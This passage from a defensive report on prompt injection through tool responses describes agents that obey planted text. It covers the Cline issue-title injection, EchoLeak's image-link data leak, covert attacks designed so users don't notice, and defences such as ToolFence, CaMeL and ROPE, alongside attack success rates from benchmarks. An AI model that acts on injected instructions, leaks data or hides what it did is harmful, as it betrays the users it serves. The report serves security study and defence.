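The defence differs too. A tool's description should stay the same, so a person can approve it once and have a program watch for changes. The security firm Trail of Bits built such a program and describes it in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). If a server adds a tool or changes a tool's description or parameters, the program withholds that tool from the model until the user approves it. If the server's general instructions change, the program blocks the whole server. Nobody could review tool responses this way, because an agent calls a tool to get text it has not seen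 before.

A tool can also return a false fact, such as the wrong account balance. This may well change the model's next call, so the notation alone does not distinguish it from poisoning. Unlike a poisoned agent, however, the agent is still pursuing the user's task, only with bad information. The two problems need different defenses, because a filter that looks for commands will miss a false balance, and checking the balance against another source will not catch a planted command. They can be hard to tell apart, since an attacker may phrase an instruction as a fact about what the task requires, as in the attack on Cline described below.

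### EchoLeak, a flaw in a finished product

The Supabase attack depended on how a developer had set up the connection. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, required no such mistake by the customer. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a worker's email and files. Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked.

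The attacker sends an employee an email phrased as an ordinary business request to the employee, and Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the system retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model's answer includes an image link whose address contains confidential data. Copilot's filter for outside links missed a form of link that gives the address separately from the text. The program that displayed the answer loaded images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. That service carried the data to the attacker's server without the employee having to click on anything.

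EchoLeak, like the mail assistant's image-link leak, involved no sending call that an allow-list or a parameter schema could refuse. Copilot also had only the employee's own access to files, so the per-user rules held throughout. The key exempt from those rules was therefore specific to the Supabase setup, and private data, untrusted text and a channel out were enough for EchoLeak.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install. Supabase could not deploy a fix this way, because developers or the makers of their coding tools ran the server themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

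Aim Security proved with EchoLeak that one email could defeat several protections in a product that thousands of businesses had already adopted. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone "weaponized" prompt injection to take data from a production AI system, but that is too strong, because they also report no evidence of its use outside research.

ShadowLeak, a related flaw, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. The agent sent its request from the provider's servers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected the leak. The flaw was gone by early August 2025, again with no evidence of victims.

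### Cline: an injection that reached users

In February 2026, an attacker used a stolen key to publish an altered version of Cline, an open-source coding tool. The theft probably began with a prompt injection. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers had set up an agent running Anthropic's Claude to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people post on the project's public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

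Adnan Khan (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that an issue title could present a malicious package as something the agent had to install before continuing. When Khan tried this on a copy of the project, the model issued the install command in every test. The package ran the attacker's code during installation, before the model could inspect it.

Cline had properly limited the sorting agent's own credentials. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), the agent could read the project's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code or publish a release. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. Code running in the agent's environment could flood the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. When the nightly job loaded those files, the attacker's code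 would run with access to the publishing keys.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. After he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within half an hour. It also began replacing its keys but deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which developers install Cline's command-line version. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that stolen keys still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

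On 17 February someone used the surviving key to publish the altered version, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The title counts each download as a machine, but one machine can download a package more than once, so fewer people may have been affected.

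The link between the injection and the stolen key rests mainly on an outside investigation. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title closely followed Khan's tests. Khan had kept his test copy public, and Bargury concludes that the attacker found it there, well before Khan's article appeared. Khan separately noticed failures in Cline's nightly jobs in the days after 28 January that were consistent with cache tampering. Rizwan confirms the weakness and the use of an exposed key, but does not say outright that the January issue led to the theft. Bargury could not recover the code that the attacker ran, so the evidence is circumstantial, but the timing and the copied method make it strong.

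Cline's harness inserted the issue title, which contained the poisoned text, into the agent's opening prompt. The text was therefore not strictly a tool response, and the attack could change the first call, C₁. Much as in the Supabase demonstration, a stranger's words steered an agent that could do things the stranger could not.

Rizwan describes the harm as low, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the attacker left the rest of Cline untouched. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point, but he still objects to Cline's low severity rating. Bargury has the better argument about severity. The damage was small because of what the attacker chose to publish, and the attacker could have used the same key to deliver malware to everyone who installed that version.

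Cline has since moved to short-lived publishing credentials and stopped using the cache in jobs that handle them. Any future agent of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. The old agent had a tool allow-list, but the list included the shell, file editing and web access. Khan recommended allowing only file reading and the few GitHub commands needed to sort issues.

Another 2026 case had a clearer financial cost. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker sent a message in Morse code on X that led two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer cryptocurrency worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Because it involved two agents, it is weaker evidence about single-agent systems than the Cline case. More such thefts seem likely. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are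 developing injection tools aimed at agents.

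## How often poisoned tool responses succeed in tests

The Supabase and Cline cases show that a stranger's text can take over an agent, but a handful of cases can't show how often such attacks succeed. Researchers estimate the rate by attacking agents many times and counting the successes. Their results range from 0% to 100%, depending largely on the model, the channel that carries the planted text and how hard the attacker tries.

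### A user task, a planted instruction and two scores

Each trial combines two tasks. The user task is ordinary work, such as summarising mail. The injection task is what the attacker wants, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address. The tester writes the injection task into a message that the agent will read while doing the user task. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent carries out the injection task.

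A low attack success rate means little by itself, because an agent that refuses every task would have a rate of zero. Testers therefore also measure utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes correctly. The figures in this table are invented to show why both scores are needed.

| Mail assistant (invented figures) | User tasks completed, of 100 | Attacks that succeed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
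| No defence | 80 | 40 |
| Defence A: refuse almost every tool call | 4 | 0 |
| Defence B: filter incoming text | 78 | 15 |
| Defence C: check each tool call | 74 | 3 |

Defence A stops the most attacks but makes the assistant unusable. With C, the assistant completes four fewer tasks than with B, but C stops twelve more attacks, so C is the better choice if the assistant can send mail or move money. B might be enough for an assistant that can only read.

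### AgentDojo, and attacks adapted to the model

Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo, the best-known test of this kind, in 2024. It provides simulated tools in four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. According to Inspect Evals' documentation page *AgentDojo*, it measures both how well a model completes its tasks and how well it resists malicious data that tools return. Because the tools are simulated, testers can run hundreds of trials cheaply and safely. But the attacks are public, so a developer can prepare a model for them.

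*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports January 2025 results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute. The team tested an agent running an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of trials. The team and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks against this particular model. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of trials on workspace tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system under attack.

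The model was the same in both tests. The 11% measures its resistance to attacks that people had devised before it existed, and the 81% its resistance to people who could study it and try again. The relation between the two is simple to write down. Let S(a, D) be the success rate of attack a against defence D, and let a₀ be a known attack:

```
fixed test:     S(a₀, D)
adapted test:   max over a of S(a, D)  ≥  S(a₀, D)
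```

The inequality holds because an attacker who finds nothing better can still use a₀. In practice the gap can be wide, because developers tend to adjust a defence until the known attacks fail and then report how rarely those attacks succeed.

CAISI also added injection tasks that AgentDojo lacked, including bulk theft of a user's files and running a program from an untrusted address. The average success rate across five injection tasks was 57%, but it varied widely by task. Attacks often got the agent to run a malicious script, but were much less successful at getting it to steal large amounts of data. The average gives a successful data theft the same weight as an innocuous email to a stranger, although the theft would do far more harm.

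About a year later, CAISI helped to analyse a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks succeeded much more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on a resistant model were likely to work on less resistant ones too, but the reverse did not hold. A test built from attacks developed on less resistant models will therefore tend to overstate how secure a more resistant model is.

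### LivePI: attacks on a working machine

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the trials in *LivePI* on a rented server with real accounts, whereas a simulated test involves no messages from real accounts and no changes to settings on a real machine. The agent was OpenClaw, the program that Cline's attacker had installed on other people's computers. It had a live browser, accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a wallet with a limited amount of real cryptocurrency. The researchers controlled all the accounts.

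The researchers made 169 attacks on each of five models. Each attack had one of five goals: to find and email out wallet credentials, switch off the firewall, run a script from the attacker, forward a summary of the inbox, or transfer cryptocurrency. The researchers presented these goals in twelve ways, such as a false record of approval or an extra item at the end of an ordinary checklist. A language model then judged whether the planted content had influenced the run and achieved the attacker's goal. For goals with a concrete effect, the researchers also checked evidence such as outgoing mail and transaction records.

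| Model | Group chat (15 attacks) | Email (50) | File on the server (50) | Public web note (50) | Link to a code repository (4) | All (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 0% | 100% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 0% | 100% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 20% | 100% | 29.6% |

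The group-chat column reflects a fault in the harness. Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code and found that it labelled tool output correctly but labelled a message from any group member as the user's own words. The models therefore had little to distinguish a stranger's message from the user's, and switching to a different model made no difference.

Those 15 attacks are not strictly tool-response poisoning, and neither are the four repository attacks, in which the harm came from code that the agent ran. The remaining 150 attacks all used text that the agent fetched with a tool. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on one of these (0.7%). The rates for the other models work out at 6% for Kimi K2.5, 18% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 19% for GLM-5 and 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of model therefore matters much more for poisoned tool responses than the totals suggest.

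The channel also matters: GLM-5 failed in half of the file attacks and none of the web-note attacks, even though the researchers used the same ten presentations and five goals for email, files and web notes. Perhaps models treat a file on the user's own machine as more trustworthy than a stranger's web page, but the results don't establish why the rates differ. Small differences in the table deserve little weight because the researchers give no confidence intervals and acknowledge that repeated runs would make the uncertainty clearer.

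Zhao and colleagues then added a defence with two layers. The first is a prompt-level filter that searches incoming text for suspicious patterns, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions, before the model reads it. The filter flags these patterns but doesn't block the text. The second layer is a policy check before each tool call. The harness applies fixed rules to the tool, its arguments, the filter's flags and earlier events in the session, then allows the call, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. For example, it may allow a shell command that inspects local files but not one that reads a secret or sends data elsewhere.

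With both layers in place, none of the 169 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 46 before. The researchers also ran 123 ordinary tasks to see how often the defence would interrupt normal work. The policy check held eight of the agent's 899 tool calls for review and blocked one, about 1% in total.

I don't expect other users of the defence to see 0%. The researchers had written seven custom rules for the resources that their attacks targeted, such as the wallet, and they say clearly that the result does not show general protection. They tested the defence with only one model and did not adapt the attacks to the defence. Even if the 169 attacks are treated as a random sample of such attacks, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.8%. The result also counts a call held for review as stopped, which assumes that the reviewer will refuse it.

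The 1% figure is encouraging, but it counts interruptions rather than failed tasks, and a single blocked call can ruin a task. Many of the tools in the ordinary tasks also fell outside the custom rules, so an office that needed rules for more of its tools would see more interruptions.

Still, the policy check has an advantage over the filter, which has to detect every way an attacker might phrase a request for the wallet's credentials. A rule that blocks access to the credentials works regardless of phrasing, as long as it covers every command that could read them.

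### Whether the user would notice

The attack success rate is the sum of the overt and covert success rates, which *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) distinguishes by whether the agent's answer mentions what it did. If an agent changes the user's password on a stranger's instruction, the success is overt when the answer mentions the change, so the user can change it back, and covert when the answer deals only with what the user asked.

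A study that appeared in August 2026 tested four models, all old by then, on 949 combinations of user task and injection task from AgentDojo. A language model judged from the final answer alone whether the user could tell that anything extra had happened.

The researchers first examined 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks. The agent stopped right after the attacker's task in 71% of overt successes and returned to the user's task before answering in 68% of covert ones. They attribute this to the agent's tendency to describe its most recent action in the final answer. They then designed an attack to make the agent more likely to return to the user's task. The table gives its success rate on each model, with the covert part in brackets.

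| Model | No defence | Classifier on tool responses | Check on each tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% (36.0%) | 12.4% (7.6%) | 11.2% (10.8%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% (23.8%) | 7.5% (5.2%) | 5.2% (4.1%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% (17.9%) | 9.1% (6.0%) | 4.0% (3.0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% (38.5%) | 6.6% (4.6%) | 20.2% (17.9%) |

Task Shield, the check on tool calls, blocks any call that does not appear to serve the user's task. It greatly reduced the number of successful attacks on every model, but a larger share of the remaining successes were covert. That share rose from 65% to 96% on Qwen3-235B and from 47% to 74% on GPT-4o mini, and it also rose on the other two models. This is probably because a harmful call can pass the check only if it resembles part of the user's task, which also makes it look unremarkable in the answer.

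The judge may exaggerate this effect, because Lee and colleagues instructed it to choose "covert" whenever a reference in the answer could plausibly belong to the user's task. They report that its verdicts agreed well with those of a second model and of people, but people did not check the verdicts for every defence.

The researchers also tried a written warning that told the model to ignore instructions in tool output. With the warning, the total attack success rate on Qwen3-235B rose slightly to 56.9%, but covert successes fell from 36.0% to 21.0%. This gave users a better chance of noticing an attack, a benefit that the total success rate doesn't measure.

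"Covert" here means only that the final answer shows no sign of the attack. The new attack often spoiled the work the user had requested. The agent running Qwen3-235B completed 90% of user tasks correctly without an attack, but only 35% under the new one. A user who gets a wrong or missing result may well suspect a problem, though probably not a changed password. Anyone who read the harness's record of tool calls would see the change.

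This study also supports the warning about fixed attacks. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with Task Shield, the simplest attack succeeded in 0.4% of trials and the new one in 20.2%. A developer who tested only the simplest attack would have thought the problem almost solved. The new attack wasn't adapted to Task Shield, so a determined attacker could probably succeed more often.

The overall rates also depend on AgentDojo's mix of settings. On Qwen3-235B with no defence, the new attack succeeded in 96% of Slack trials but 33% of workspace trials. Workspace trials make up 560 of the 949, which lowers the overall rate to 55%. If each setting had counted equally, the rate would have been 75%.

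### What developers report about newer models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, and the success rates are much lower than those for the older models. Anthropic developed its main prompt injection test for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes the test as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports 2.0% for 15 attempts, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. For agents that operate a web browser, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based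 prompt injection*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra, on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its competitions. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

Opus 5's attack success rate of 2.0% in Anthropic's document and Astra's 8.5% in OpenAI's are not directly comparable, because the two attack collections differ in size and OpenAI's may be harder. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both documents, with a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's, although both tests allowed 15 attempts. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was a little under a third, which suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better. This comparison is still rough, because the difference in difficulty may not be the same for every model, and because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched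 on.

Astra did far better in OpenAI's internal test, resisting 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra to resist injection, so Astra would be expected to do well against it. The Gray Swan result is better evidence because people outside OpenAI devised those attacks, but they did so in competitions held by April, months before Astra's release. Neither developer's figure on the Gray Swan attacks is comparable to the 81% success rate that the government team reached by adapting its attacks to one model.

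Results are also hard to compare over time, because developers retire a test once their models do too well on it. Anthropic replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark for this reason, and OpenAI dropped two of its own. Earlier documents also differed in scope. VentureBeat compared the published results for the previous models and found that Anthropic reported on four kinds of agent, with repeated attempts for several of them, while OpenAI gave a single score for one kind and Google gave none.

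### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose that an attack on the mail assistant succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who sends a hundred messages gets a hundred chances. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts at rate p is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k

p = 0.01, k = 100:   1 − 0.99^100  ≈  0.63
```

So a defence that stops 99% of attempts would fail about 63% of the time against someone willing to send a hundred emails.

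However, attempts are rarely independent. Some of the tests above recorded rates for both one attempt and several, so one can compare the formula with the measurements. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports two more results, from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
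| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic's test) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI's five tasks) | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |

(The 63% for Opus 4.5 matches the example above only by coincidence.)

The measured success rate for repeated attacks is in every case lower than it would be if attempts were independent, probably mainly because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Consider two assistants against which attacks succeed 1% of the time on average. The first has a 1% chance of failing in every scenario, so at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed 63% of the time. The second always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest, so its average stays at 1% even when attacks are repeated. Real agents fall somewhere in between. Developers therefore can't predict the success rate of repeated attacks from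 a single-attempt average and need to measure it directly.

The formula isn't an upper limit either, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. The government team in 2025 learned enough to raise its success rate from 11% to 81%. An attacker needs some feedback to learn this way, and many systems provide it. In the Supabase demonstration, for example, the stranger could read the replies to the ticket and would have known at once whether an attempt had worked.

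If an attacker sends one message to a hundred companies that use the same assistant, the message will probably work at many of them or at almost none, because the model and the text are the same each time.

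## ToolFence: tool allow-lists, parameter schemas and checks on arguments

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill. The agent reads the bill and a message in which an attacker has planted a different account number and an instruction to use it. The model then calls the right tool with the right amount but the attacker's account number. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking, because the attacker keeps the tool the task requires and changes only an argument. The paper's defence, also called ToolFence, checks where the account number came from before the harness makes the payment. Simpler checks use fewer resources and stop many other bad calls, but they can't stop this one.

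### Four calls from a mail assistant

Suppose that the mail assistant may now send replies, and that the user says, "Answer Alice's last message and tell her three o'clock is fine." The harness holds an allow-list, and a schema for the sending tool:

```
allowed_tools = ["list_messages", "read_message", "send_message"]

send_message_schema = {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "to":      {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[^@ ]+@[^@ ]+$"},
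    "subject": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200},
    "body":    {"type": "string", "maxLength": 5000}
  },
  "required": ["to", "subject", "body"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema requires three pieces of text and rejects any extra argument. The pattern for `to` accepts anything that looks roughly like an email address, with one @ sign and no spaces. Here are four calls that the model might emit:

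```
delete_message {"id": 412}

send_message   {"to": "Alice", "subject": "Re: Thursday",
                "body": "Three is fine."}

send_message   {"to": "m.stone@example.net", "subject": "Re: Thursday",
                "body": "Three is fine."}

send_message   {"to": "alice@example.com", "subject": "Re: Thursday",
                "body": "Three is fine. We would pay up to $410,000."}
```

The table adds one more check, which compares the recipient with the address that Alice wrote from.

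| Call | Allow-list | Schema | Recipient check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a message | refuses | | |
| Reply to "Alice", with no address | accepts | refuses | |
| Reply to a stranger's address | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Reply to Alice, with a private figure | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The reply to Alice passes every check, even though it reveals the top price the user's company would pay for the office she is selling. The model copied that private figure from another email. Alice may have planted the instruction in her own message, as the stranger did with the Supabase ticket.

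A developer could write Alice's address into the schema as the only permitted value, but then the assistant couldn't answer anyone else. The right recipient depends on what the user has just asked for, so the harness needs a rule that changes with the task.

An allow-list can also change with the task. In a defence called Tool Filter, a model picks the tools for each task before the agent reads any outside text. When Li and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 1.5%, but the share of tasks completed without an attack also fell, from 66.3% to 48.3%. The attack success rate was low in large part because of which attacks were tested. Of the 629 combinations of user task and injection task in their version of AgentDojo, 524 require a tool that the user's task does not, and only 85 reuse the task's own tools. An attacker who expects an allow-list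 would prefer an attack that reuses those tools.

### Checking a call, or constraining what the model can write

A harness that validates calls waits for the model to finish one and then tests it against the schema. Constrained decoding applies the schema earlier, while the model is still writing. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual method. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. A separate program works out which tokens could continue a valid call and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If pⱼ is the original probability of token j, and mⱼ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the model chooses with these probabilities instead:

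```
p′ⱼ = mⱼ pⱼ / (m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + ... + mₙpₙ)
```

Imposing the schema prevents mistakes such as a missing bracket or a misspelt argument name, but it doesn't ensure that the call is correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test on a standard collection of tool-calling problems. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and imposing the schema changed their share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of the errors that remain, including a tax calculation that satisfies the schema but omits an optional argument the model could have inferred.

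Constrained decoding can also hide an error that validation would catch. If the model doesn't know Alice's email address and addresses a call to "Alice", validation rejects the call, and the model can read the error and look up the address. Under constrained decoding, the model has to write something with an @ sign, so it may invent an address. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) describes a similar effect on the choice of tool. If the constraint permits only the names of the available tools, the model can't choose to call none, and it may answer a legal question by requesting a weather report. Developers can avoid this by including "no tool" among the permitted answers.

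Neither method establishes that the user wanted the call. A `send_message` call can be valid even if a stranger's text prompted it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, in which text that entered as data gains the authority of the user's request.

### How ToolFence authorises a call

ToolFence sits between the model and its tools. It relies on a manifest, a reviewed list that records what each tool does and which of its arguments are sensitive. The recipient of a payment is sensitive, for example, because changing it changes who gets the money. ToolFence then handles a task like this:

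1. A separate model reads the user's request, the manifest and the tools' schemas, but no outside text. It writes a set of permits, which Li and colleagues call capabilities.
2. Each permit names a tool and the number of times the agent may use it. It also gives a rule for each argument: the value must match one in the user's request or a trusted record, or it must come from a particular field that a particular tool returned, or the agent may choose it freely.
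3. When the agent proposes a call, an ordinary program called the monitor looks for a permit that covers it. The monitor compares the actual arguments with the permit's rules, and checks that the task has reached the right stage and that the permit has a use left.
4. If everything matches, the monitor reserves one use and the call goes ahead. If an argument breaks its rule, the monitor refuses the call and tells the agent.
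5. If no permit covers this kind of call, another isolated model decides whether the user's request justifies a new one. The agent must then propose the call again, and the monitor checks it against the new permit.

A permit for the reply to Alice might look like this:

```
tool:     send_message
to:       the sender of Alice's message, as returned by read_message
subject:  free
body:     free
uses:     1
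```

The monitor would block the reply to the stranger because the address doesn't match, and it would also block a second copy of the reply to Alice. The rule has to specify Alice's message, because a rule that allowed replies to any sender would also allow replies to every stranger whose mail the assistant reads. But the monitor would still allow the reply with the private figure, because an assistant that composes replies must be free to write the body.

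The model therefore works out what the request requires, and fixed rules then check each call against those requirements. Li and colleagues describe the monitor as a guarded coloured Petri net, a formal model of a workflow in which a step becomes possible only when certain conditions hold. The program implements this as a ledger of permits, evidence and remaining uses. If a connection fails and nobody knows whether a payment went through, the ledger keeps that use on hold so the agent can't pay twice.

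ToolFence uses the second model because nobody can foresee every step of a task. For example, a user may ask the agent to reply to an email with a file from a cloud drive, and the permits written at the start may omit the search for the file. ToolFence also stores the kinds of permit it has approved, without their values, so it doesn't have to call the model again for the same kind of step in a later session.

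### How ToolFence did in tests

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with a dozen other defences on four collections of attacks and four agent models. The table shows the results for Qwen3-max and includes CaMeL, the two-model defence that Supabase recommends, for comparison. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Attacks | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
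|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: text in tool responses | 21.2%; 66.3% | 0.0%; 43.1% | 0.0%; 64.3% |
| ASB: tool responses and stored memory | 40.2%; 71.5% | 10.4%; 45.3% | 4.2%; 67.2% |
| MCPTox: tool descriptions | 38.1%; 67.2% | 12.3%; 44.4% | 6.1%; 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: instructions spread over many records | 76.3%; 62.4% | 35.2%; 40.1% | 29.4%; 61.1% |

ToolFence had or tied for the lowest attack success rate in all 15 combinations of model and attack collection that the researchers could complete. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against any of the four models. The agent also finished more tasks under attack with ToolFence than without it (62.1% compared with 55.2% on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max).

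The argument checks did the most to stop attacks. In a separate test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time without a defence and 5.1% of the time with ToolFence. Removing only the argument rules raised the rate to 24.0%. Stopping ToolFence from issuing new permits during a task instead did not make attacks more successful, but the agent completed only 35.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% with the full system and 40.1% with no defence.

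On 200 AgentDojo trials with Qwen3-max, the average run took 6.3 seconds with no defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence (1.63 times as long) and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL (almost 13 times as long). Li and colleagues don't report the cost in money. Their token counts cover the agent, whose usage ToolFence barely changed, but not ToolFence's own models. In the ASB test, ToolFence called its reviewing model about 0.9 times per task. A defence that used a model to check every call did so 2.8 times per task and let more attacks through.

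The 0% result on AgentDojo warrants caution, as does any result from a test with fixed attacks. The researchers used six standard wordings, and the AgentLAB attacks had been prepared against a different model. Nobody adapted an attack to ToolFence. The 29.4% result on AgentLAB is more informative because those attacks build a plausible case for the harmful step over several records. Li and colleagues found that such a case can mislead the reviewing model into approving an overly broad permit, which the monitor then enforces exactly as written.

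A rule about sources also fails when the user has been deceived. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user's request gives the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence accepts the number because it comes from the user, the most trusted source.

### CaMeL and ROPE: where a value came from

The idea of tracking an argument's source is older than ToolFence. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, the privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone, and a special interpreter runs it. The program calls the quarantined model for steps such as finding the time that Alice proposed. The interpreter labels every value with its source and the people who may read it, and checks the labels before each tool call. If the company's top price carried a label that excluded Alice, CaMeL could block the reply that passed every other check, but somebody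 would first have to decide who may read each message.

Agents protected by CaMeL complete fewer tasks. The privileged model must plan without seeing what the agent will find, so it does badly when the next step depends on an email or a search result. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports that attacks succeeded against CaMeL at most 0.28% of the time. But on AgentDyn, a test in which plans often have to change along the way, the agent with GPT-4o mini completed 25% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 65% with no defence.

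Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, leave the agent to plan as it likes and check only the sensitive arguments of calls that change something or send data out. ROPE accepts values from three kinds of source:

- the user's own request and account identity;
- content from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as an email from Alice's verified address;
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as the product numbers in a list of past orders.

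Before the task begins, a model called the router reads the request and selects which of these sources may supply each sensitive argument. An ordinary program then compares each argument's value with the text from its permitted sources. It matches whole values only, so a trusted text that mentions `notevil.com` does not permit `evil.com`. Ma and colleagues prove that rewording an injection cannot change the decision about a given value if the platform's records of origin are accurate. The attacker can still change which calls the model emits, but the address in those calls must pass the same test.

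On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded only 0.2% to 0.3% of the time against four models using ROPE. With GPT-4o mini, ROPE cut the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%. Letting an automated attacker revise its wording against the running defence made almost no difference. This is better evidence than ToolFence has, although the attacker had only six rounds of revision.

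Some of the other defences in these tests caused harm themselves. PFI, for example, hides outside data from the planning model. In one task, a user asked the agent to send some SSH keys, which identify a person to a server, to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. PFI hid the address, so the model invented one and the agent sent the keys there, with no attacker involved. Under ROPE, which lets the model read everything, the agent sent the keys to the right person.

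ROPE blocks some legitimate tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appears only in the bill, which anyone might have altered, so ROPE refuses the payment even though there is no attack. Of the 96 tasks that failed after ROPE refused a call with no attack present, 83 failed for this reason. ToolFence's rules, by contrast, permit a payment to the account in a bill if the user names that bill. ToolFence therefore completes more ordinary tasks, but an attacker who can edit the bill will receive the payment. The better choice depends on who can edit the bill, which neither program can determine from the request.

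The reply with the private figure would probably pass ROPE as well. In one trial, the user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and text planted in the article led the agent to send her a phishing link too. The user had chosen Alice, so ROPE accepted the call. Of the 51 attacks that got past ROPE under standard wording, 21 sent harmful content to a permitted destination. In another 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, which involves no tool call.

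### SPILLWAY and the sender field

ROPE needs a capable router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, and when they replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. Ignoring every router decision that loosened a default rule cut the rate to zero, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks.

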